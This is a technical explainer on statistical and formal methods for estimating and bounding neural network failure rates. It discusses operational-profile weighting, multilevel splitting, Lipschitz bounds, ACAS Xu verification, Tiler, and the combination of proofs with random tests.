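The workshop paper divides the latent space into cells, ranks them by weight and evaluates only the k heaviest. This uses a limited budget on the most common kinds of picture but leaves out the rare ones. For example, the post office's postmarked pictures may be missing from the estimate if they are spread thinly over many light cells.

Using the latent space also weakens the argument about labels. Yang and colleagues measured the distance between classes in pixel space, but the autoencoder may place a 1 and a 7 much closer together than they are in pixel space.

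#### A random sample of balls

Dong and colleagues give up the grid altogether:

1. Compress every data point and estimate the density w_i at its position in the latent space.
2. Rebuild each picture from its compressed form and place a ball around it in pixel space.
3. Choose k balls at random, with replacement, and estimate the failure rate p̂_i inside each one.
4. Calculate the weighted average, Σ w_i p̂_i / Σ w_i.

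Rare pictures now have a chance of being selected. Every ball also starts from a labelled picture, so the network's own predictions no longer determine which answer counts as correct.

However, the balls do not cover the whole input domain. Shifting a handwritten 7 by one pixel can move it far outside a ball of radius 0.3, just as it moved the image to a different cell of a pixel grid. A new scan will therefore probably lie outside every ball, even if the dataset contains many similar 7s. The average describes noisy copies of images in the dataset, so applying it to new images requires assuming that the network does equally well on both.

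Weighting the balls by density also counts the frequency of common kinds of picture twice if the data points follow the operational profile. Those kinds already have more balls, so a plain average over random balls would give them the right influence. In the earlier office example, 90% of digits are neat and 10% are hurried. The network fails on 1% of the neat digits and 10% of the hurried ones, so the true failure rate is 1.9%. If the density is nine times as high for neat digits, the double weighting gives them 81 times the influence of hurried ones, and the estimate falls to 1.1%.

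This may explain why the revised paper's estimate for MNIST is only 0.000474, about 50 times smaller than the test error and almost 80 times smaller than the workshop paper's estimate. With equal weights, the average was above the test error. Dong and colleagues attribute the difference to a very uneven operational profile. But if the data follow that profile, the equally weighted average is the better estimate of how often the network fails near its data.

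The sample has 70,000 balls, which is also the number of pictures in the whole MNIST dataset, including 60,000 for training. If the sample includes balls around those training pictures, most of the balls surround digits whose correct labels the network learned in training.

Dong and colleagues add a seventh assumption, that sampling the balls is the main source of uncertainty, and ignore errors in the weights and in each ball's failure rate. Their variance formula divides by k − 1, as if all the balls had equal weight. If 1% of 10,000 balls carry half the total weight, the sample is about as informative as 400 equally weighted balls.

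They also compared the method with simple random sampling on a medical decision-support model with 11 inputs. With 100,000 random samples, the two gave equivalent estimates. The comparison is a useful check on the calculation, but it cannot show whether the balls represent new photographs, because that problem is less severe with so few inputs.

### Measuring a very small failure rate inside a ball

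In many balls, the network fails so rarely that simple sampling would find no failures. For these, Dong and colleagues use multilevel splitting, which breaks a rare event into a series of more common ones. Webb, Rainforth and colleagues adapted this method to neural networks in *A Statistical Approach to Assessing Neural Network Robustness* (2018).

The method needs a score s(x) that shows how close an input is to failing. For a classifier, s is the highest score among the wrong answers minus the score of the correct answer. It is negative when the network is right and reaches zero when it fails. The calculation goes as follows:

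1. Draw N random pictures from the ball and calculate s for each.
2. Find the level that the top tenth of them reach, and discard the rest.
3. Copy the surviving pictures at random until there are N again.
4. Move each copy by a series of small random steps, rejecting any step that takes it below the level.
5. Repeat from step 2 with a higher level each time, until the level reaches zero.
6. Multiply together the fractions that survived.

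For a failure rate of 3 in 10 million, six rounds each keep a tenth of the pictures, and 30% of the last set fail (0.1⁶ × 0.3 = 0.0000003). With N = 1,000 and 100 small steps per copy, this takes about 600,000 runs of the network. The standard error is at best about 24% of the failure rate. Simple sampling would need about 60 million runs for the same precision.

The copies start out identical, so the small steps must move them far enough apart. Otherwise, the next round has far fewer than N independent pictures, and errors build up over the rounds. Webb and colleagues also need a stopping rule for balls where the network never fails, because the level would never reach zero. They stop when the running product drops below a chosen minimum and report a probability of zero, which means only that the estimated probability is below that minimum.

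Webb and colleagues count an input as a failure if the network predicts a different class for it than for the centre of the ball. Zhao and colleagues compare the predicted class with the correct label instead, because a classifier that labels every picture "dog" would have no failures under the first definition.

For one MNIST picture, the revised paper reports a failure rate of 5.85 × 10⁻¹⁹ inside a ball of radius 0.3. A search for the smallest change that would make the same network misclassify the picture found one of size 0.3151, just outside the ball. As in the two-sphere experiment, there were failures close to the original input that random sampling would almost never find.

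### Later work

Some later papers keep the weighted sum but use larger regions. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues cite the workshop paper in their work on language models. *More Agents, More Reliable?* extends that approach to several language models working together. It divides the inputs by features that predict difficulty, such as task type and available evidence, and estimates each model's failure rate in each region. It then combines these rates according to how the models depend on one another, and weights the regions by use.

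Large regions suit text better than small balls do, because a small change in wording can change the correct label. Adding "not" to a question, for example, can reverse the correct answer. The weights are still difficult to find. *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models* notes that a full operational profile would need frequencies for combinations of users' intentions, languages, expertise and document types.

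*The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) studies a yes-or-no classifier under a single, stable operational profile, instead of dividing the input space into regions. It treats the probabilities of a false alarm and a missed detection as separate unknowns. An assessor states some prior beliefs about them, and the method uses every probability distribution compatible with those beliefs. The result is the least favourable conclusion that any of these distributions supports once the data are taken into account. The assessor doesn't have to choose one distribution without good evidence, but still has to justify the prior beliefs and the assumption that the profile is stable.

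## When one check per region covers every input

A passing test shows that a network is right at one input. To extend that result to the surrounding region, the tester needs to know that the correct answer doesn't change within it, and that the network's answer doesn't either. The r-separation of image datasets gives some support for the first condition. No number of passing random tests can establish the second, but engineers can do so by limiting how fast the output changes, rounding the inputs, or computing bounds on the output over the whole region.

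### A limit on how fast the output can change

For a classifier, let the margin m(x) be the score of the correct answer at input x minus the highest score of any other answer. The network is right wherever the margin is positive. A **Lipschitz constant** L for the margin is a number such that

|m(x) − m(y)| ≤ L · (distance between x and y)

for every pair of inputs with the same correct answer. The distance here is the largest difference in any single input, called the maximum norm.

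In a cell with centre c and side s, no point is more than s/2 from the centre. The margin anywhere in the cell is therefore at least m(c) − L·s/2, which is positive if

s < 2m(c)/L.

If L is 10 and the margin at a cell's centre is 0.5, the cell's side can be at most 0.1, and at exactly 0.1 a tie is possible on the cell's edges. If every cell has that margin at its centre, the unit square needs 10² = 100 tests and the five-dimensional cube needs 10⁵ = 100,000. If the tester can prove only that L is at most 20, the five-dimensional cube needs 20⁵ = 3.2 million tests.

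L must be an upper limit on how steeply the output changes, and the tester can calculate one from the network's weights. Sampling gives only a lower limit, because the output may change more steeply between untested inputs. Most of the networks below consist of ReLU neurons, which output the weighted sum of their inputs if it is positive and zero otherwise. For each layer, the tester adds up the absolute values of the weights going into each neuron and takes the largest total. The product of these largest totals across the layers is a valid constant for each output score, and the sum of two scores' constants is valid for the difference between them.

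This product is often far too high because it assumes that the worst case occurs in every layer at once. Five layers with totals of 3 each give 3⁵ = 243. Even if that were the constant for the margin, a network with five inputs would need about 850 billion cells. A separate constant for each cell can be much smaller, since it has to hold only for inputs in that cell.

At the network's decision boundary, the margin is zero, so the permitted cell size shrinks to zero whatever the constant. This doesn't matter if the classes are well separated and the boundary lies in the gap between them, because real inputs don't occur there. If the classes touch, some cells will always remain undecided.

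The same argument works for networks that output a quantity, such as a steering angle. Suppose the correct output, as a function of the input, has Lipschitz constant K, and the network's error at the centre of a cell is e. The error anywhere in the cell is then at most e + (L + K)·s/2. With e = 0.2, L = 10, K = 2 and s = 0.1, the error is at most 0.8.

### Rounding the inputs first

An engineer can also keep the output constant within each cell. *Verifying Low-dimensional Input Neural Networks via Input Quantization* (Jia and Rinard, 2021) does this by putting a layer in front of the network to round each input to the nearest point on a fixed grid. The network then receives the same input for every point in a cell, so running it once per grid point gives every output the system can produce.

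They applied this to ACAS Xu, which advises unmanned aircraft on how to avoid collisions. Its advice originally came from a two-gigabyte lookup table, which other engineers compressed into 45 small networks. Each network takes five inputs: the distance to the other aircraft (the intruder), two angles and two speeds. It scores five possible pieces of advice: a weak or strong turn to either side, and "clear of conflict", meaning no turn.

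Jia and Rinard couldn't get the original training data, so they adapted an open-source version of the table and trained two networks of their own. The table has 32 distances, 41 values for each of two angles and four values for each of two speeds, which makes 860,672 grid points (32 × 41 × 41 × 4 × 4). They also checked one safety property, that the network advises a strong left turn when an intruder is in a certain nearby position, even if the previous advice was a weak right.

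| Check | Small network | Large network |
|---|---|---|
| All 860,672 grid points | 0.384 seconds | 0.866 seconds |
| The 60 grid points for the safety property | 0.002 seconds | 0.002 seconds |
| The same property with ReluVal | 0.622 seconds | 171 seconds |

The verifier ReluVal analyses the network's internal calculations over a continuous region, which is harder than checking 60 points. The two methods also prove different things, because the grid check covers only the network with the rounding layer attached. If the aircraft runs the network without that layer, an input between grid points can produce advice that nobody has checked.

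The set of 60 points also seems slightly too small. The property covers intruder angles from −0.4 to −0.14 radians, and the grid angles are about 0.157 apart. An angle of −0.4 rounds to −0.471, so the advice for some intruders inside the property's range comes from a grid point outside it. Jia and Rinard's definition includes such points, but they describe the 60 as the points within the property's limits. Checking the entire grid avoids the problem and still takes less than a second.

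Rounding also gives the same advice to every encounter in a cell, even where a finer distinction would be safer. Jia and Rinard rely on earlier simulations in which using the nearest table entry gave effective advice. But engineers can run the check on the same hardware and software the aircraft uses, so it accounts for small arithmetic errors that many verifiers leave out.

The large network's preferred advice was correct at 98.54% of grid points, with the table as the oracle. This figure has no sampling error, because Jia and Rinard tested every grid point. But it counts every point equally, so it doesn't measure how often the advice would be correct in use.

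#### From single outputs to whole encounters

A network can satisfy a property like the one about left turns and still cause a collision, because the aircraft keeps moving and receives new advice every second. *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe* (Bak and Tran, 2022) analyses this closed loop, in which each piece of advice changes the next input. The analysis uses the original 45 prototype networks, not Jia and Rinard's, and makes favourable assumptions: perfect sensors, an aircraft that follows advice immediately, and an intruder that flies straight at constant speed.

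Bak and Tran rounded the positions, speeds and headings, then worked backwards from near collisions, in which the aircraft are at the same altitude and less than 500 feet apart horizontally. For each group of near-collision states, their program found the states one second earlier from which the network's advice would lead there. It repeated this until no earlier states remained or the aircraft were more than 60,760 feet apart, where the system is not yet active. If the search reaches that distance, the rounded system can let a distant encounter become a near collision.

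The first attempt divided the near collisions into about 1.27 million groups and found an unsafe encounter within a minute. Bak and Tran replayed encounters like this from the same starting points without rounding, and the original system also failed. In one of them, the aircraft was already moving out of the intruder's path when the system turned it back.

They proved the rounded system safe when the aircraft flies at 1,000 to 1,200 feet per second by checking 3.7 million cases in about 32 minutes. At 964 feet per second, they found a near collision in the original system.

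Random simulation would probably have missed that last encounter, in which the aircraft start at different altitudes. For encounters of this kind, batches of 1.5 million random simulations averaged 0.07 near collisions each, so about 93% of batches would contain none. A batch with none gives a 95% upper limit of 2 in a million on the average failure rate. That limit is correct, but it does not rule out the encounter. Across 150 million such simulations, the fastest aircraft in a near collision was flying at 343 feet per second.

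### Bounding the output over a whole region

Engineers can leave the network unchanged and calculate the lowest and highest outputs it can give in each region. *Correctness Verification of Neural Networks* (Yang and Rinard, 2019) does this with a method called Tiler. The paper's network takes a 32-by-32-pixel picture of a road and estimates how far the camera is from the centre line and which way the camera points.

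A grid on the 1,024 pixels would be impossible. But the simulated scene has only two things that can vary, the camera's sideways offset (from −40 to 40 units of roughly 5 centimetres) and its angle (from −60° to 60°). Tiler therefore divides the possible camera positions instead of the possible pictures:

1. Divide the camera positions into small rectangles, called tiles.
2. Find the range of correct answers in each tile. For offset, this is the range from one side of the tile to the other.
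3. Calculate the darkest and lightest value that each pixel can take within the tile. These ranges form a box that contains every picture the camera could take there.
4. Calculate the lowest and highest output the network can give for any picture in the box.
5. Compare the two ranges. If the correct answer lies between l and u and the output lies between l′ and u′, the error is at most the larger of u′ − l and u − l′.

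For example, if a tile covers offsets from 10.0 to 10.1 and the network's output for the tile's box lies between 9.8 and 10.4, the error is at most 0.4.

The fourth step is the hard one. The simplest approach passes the range of every neuron through the network layer by layer, but this can make the final range far too wide. Suppose two neurons both output x, which lies between 0 and 1, and the next neuron subtracts one from the other. The result is always 0, but the ranges alone allow anything from −1 to 1. Yang and Rinard instead describe the whole network as an optimisation problem, with a yes-or-no variable for each ReLU neuron that could be on or off. They solve it four times per tile, for the minimum and maximum of each of the two outputs. Another option is to bound the local Lipschitz constant.

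The grid had 800 × 1,200 = 960,000 tiles, each 0.1 units by 0.1 degrees. The calculation took about 15 hours on 40 processors, or a little over two processor-seconds per tile.

| | Camera offset (units) | Camera angle |
|---|---|---|
| Proved maximum error | 12.66 | 7.13° |
| Largest error in sampled pictures | 9.12 | 4.08° |

The true maximum offset error lies between 9.12 and 12.66 units, or roughly 46 to 63 centimetres. Errors this large can occur only in a small part of the domain, because the proved limit is below 2.65 units for 99% of camera positions, a percentage that is also unweighted.

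Part of the gap between proved and sampled errors comes from the method. Even a network that always gave the exact offset would get an error limit of 0.1, the width of a tile. The box of pixel ranges also includes pictures the camera could never take, because it allows each pixel to vary independently.

Smaller tiles reduce both effects. Yang and Rinard tried widths from 0.05 to 0.8, and the limits became tighter with each reduction. The computation was fastest at a width of about 0.2. Smaller tiles gave tighter limits but took longer in total because there were more of them. Larger tiles also took longer, because more neurons could be either on or off, which made each optimisation harder.

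The guarantee covers only pictures from this simulated camera, with no rain, shadows or other cars. Yang and Rinard expect the method to work for other problems that have few varying quantities and an exact model of how those quantities produce the input. At the post office, a tester could use it for shifts and rotations of one scan, because three numbers describe them. There is no comparable formula for all the ways people write a 7.

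Tiler also has a version for classifiers. It marks a tile 0 if all its pictures have the same correct answer and the lowest possible score for that answer is above the highest possible score for every other answer. Otherwise it marks the tile 1, which means the network may be right on every picture in the tile but isn't guaranteed to be.

### Measuring the unsafe share of an input space

When proofs succeed in some regions and fail in others, the tester needs to know how much of the domain is unsafe. Nobody can count the unsafe inputs in a continuous domain, so *Analyzing Adversarial Inputs in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024) instead measures the portion of the input space that they fill. *The #DNN-Verification Problem* (2023) calls this portion the violation rate and describes how to calculate it exactly. A program uses a verifier to check whether a region contains both safe and unsafe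 inputs. If it does, the program cuts the region in half and checks each half the same way. At the end, it adds up the sizes of the unsafe parts.

The violation rate equals the failure rate only if inputs are evenly spread over the domain. Otherwise, the tester has to add up the probabilities of the violating regions instead of their sizes.

The exact calculation is #P-hard, so practical programs stop early and leave some regions undecided. If a program has proved that every input in some regions passes and every input in others fails, the failure rate must satisfy

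F ≤ p ≤ F + U,

where F is the total weight of the failing regions and U is the total weight of the undecided ones. If the weights are correct, this range is certain and involves no confidence level.

*Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks via Efficient Probabilistic Hull Generation* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) calculates such a range for inputs that follow a normal distribution. When the inputs are independent, the weight of a box is the product of one probability per input. The program repeatedly takes the undecided box with the largest weight, runs the network on sample inputs from it and uses the results to estimate the boundary between safe and unsafe inputs. It cuts the box along that estimate, and a verifier called CROWN then tries to prove each piece safe or unsafe. A bad estimate wastes time but can't make the range wrong, because only the verifier classifies the pieces.

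They tested whether nine of the ACAS Xu networks avoid advising "clear of conflict" when they should advise a turn. The undecided weight ranged from 1.5% to 7.6%, and the parallel version of the program took between 47 seconds and about six and a half minutes. A simpler method that always halved the longest side didn't finish within two hours on any of the nine. On a rocket-landing controller with nine inputs, the undecided weight ranged from 8% to 65%.

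Some of that difference comes from the settings, because the program ignored boxes with weights below 0.001 for the rocket and below 0.00001 for the aircraft. But extra inputs also make the problem harder. With d inputs, halving each side of every undecided box halves the undecided weight, while the boundary crosses about 2^(d−1) times as many boxes, or 16 times for five inputs and 256 times for nine. Li, Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their method still has this growth in the worst case.

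### Combining proved and sampled regions

Random tests can narrow the range that the proofs leave. The proved regions need no tests, so the tester draws all n inputs from the undecided part, following the operational profile within it. If p_U is the failure rate there, the overall rate is

p = F + U·p_U.

Replacing p_U with the observed failure share p̂_U gives the usual stratified estimate. The proved regions have no within-stratum variance, so the estimate's standard error is U·√(p_U(1 − p_U)/n).

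For one of the nine aircraft networks, Li, Chen and colleagues proved that 92.3% of the weight is safe and 2.8% is unsafe, leaving 4.9% undecided. The failure rate is therefore between 2.8% and 7.7%. Suppose a tester runs 1,000 random tests in the undecided part and 40% of them fail.

| Method | Failure rate | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Proofs only | 2.8% to 7.7% | none |
| Proofs and 1,000 tests in the undecided part | 4.7% | 0.08 percentage points |
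| 1,000 random tests, no proofs | about 4.7% | 0.67 percentage points |

Random testing alone would need about 79,000 tests to match the combined method. But the proofs for this network took about 190 seconds, and far more tests than that can run in the same time. Jia and Rinard ran a network of similar size on about 2.2 million inputs a second on one processor core. At that speed, 190 seconds is enough for about 400 million random tests, which would reduce the standard error to about 0.001 percentage points.

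If a computer can check the property automatically, estimating the average usually takes less computation with random testing than with proofs. Proofs are worth the extra computation when someone needs to know that no input in a region fails, including inputs that an adversary might choose. They also remain valid when the operational profile changes, although the tester has to update the regions' weights and may need new tests where the proofs were inconclusive.

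If all the tests pass, the upper limit on p_U can be combined with the proofs in the same way. Suppose proofs cover 96% of the weight, no region has been proved unsafe, and 300 random tests in the remaining 4% all pass. With 95% confidence, p_U, the failure rate within that 4%, is below about 1%, so the overall failure rate is below about 0.04%. Reaching the same limit without the proofs would take about 7,500 passing tests.

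#### Accepting a region after enough passes

Marzari, Bicego and colleagues (2025), in *On the Probabilistic Learnability of Compact Neural Network Preimage Bounds*, replace the proofs themselves with tests. Their program trains a collection of decision trees on sample inputs to find boxes in which the network seems to satisfy a property. It then draws n random inputs from each box and accepts the box only if all of them satisfy the property. To show with confidence 1 − δ that at least a fraction R of the box does so, it needs

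n = ln δ / ln R

tests. This is the rule for passing tests solved for n. For R = 0.99 and 95% confidence, n is 299.

An accepted box may still contain failing inputs, so a tester who adds it to the upper bound on p should count up to 1 − R of its weight as failing. Because the program draws its tests uniformly, R measures a fraction of the box's volume, which may differ from the probability in use. The confidence level applies to one box at a time. To be 95% confident about 1,000 boxes at once, the tester can divide δ by 1,000, which raises the number of tests per box from 299 to 986.

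Marzari and colleagues' program skips the new tests if a box already contains n training samples. This weakens the guarantee because the trees used those same samples to draw the box, so running new tests every time is safer.

#### Networks with hundreds of inputs

*BaB-prob* (Wang and Tsiotras, 2025) handles much larger networks by dividing the behaviour of the neurons instead of the input space. A ReLU neuron is either on or off, and fixing the state of every neuron makes the network's output a linear function of its inputs. The method splits one uncertain neuron at a time into its two cases and adds up the probability bounds from all the cases. The number of cases depends on how many neurons are uncertain, not directly on the number of inputs.

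The tests used networks that classify handwritten digits (784 inputs) and small colour photographs (3,072 inputs). For each picture, the program had two minutes to determine whether the network would keep its correct answer at least 95% of the time under a small amount of random noise.

| Network | Inputs | Questions answered |
|---|---|---|
| Digits, 2 hidden layers of 256 neurons | 784 | 100% |
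| Digits, 10 hidden layers of 1,024 neurons | 784 | 57% |
| Photographs, largest convolutional network | 3,072 | 33% |
| ACAS Xu | 5 | 48% |

The figures are for whichever of their two versions did better. On ACAS Xu, an existing method that divides the input space answered 92% of the questions, so splitting neurons is not always the better choice for networks with few inputs.

These results cover far less of the input domain than one might expect from the number of inputs, because each concerns slightly noisy copies of a single picture, much like one of the small balls in Dong and colleagues' method. Wang and Tsiotras also estimate the probabilities by random sampling, since exact calculation takes too long with so many inputs. Their answers therefore hold only at a stated confidence level, above 99.99% in nearly all cases, and the network may still fail on up to 5% of the noisy copies.
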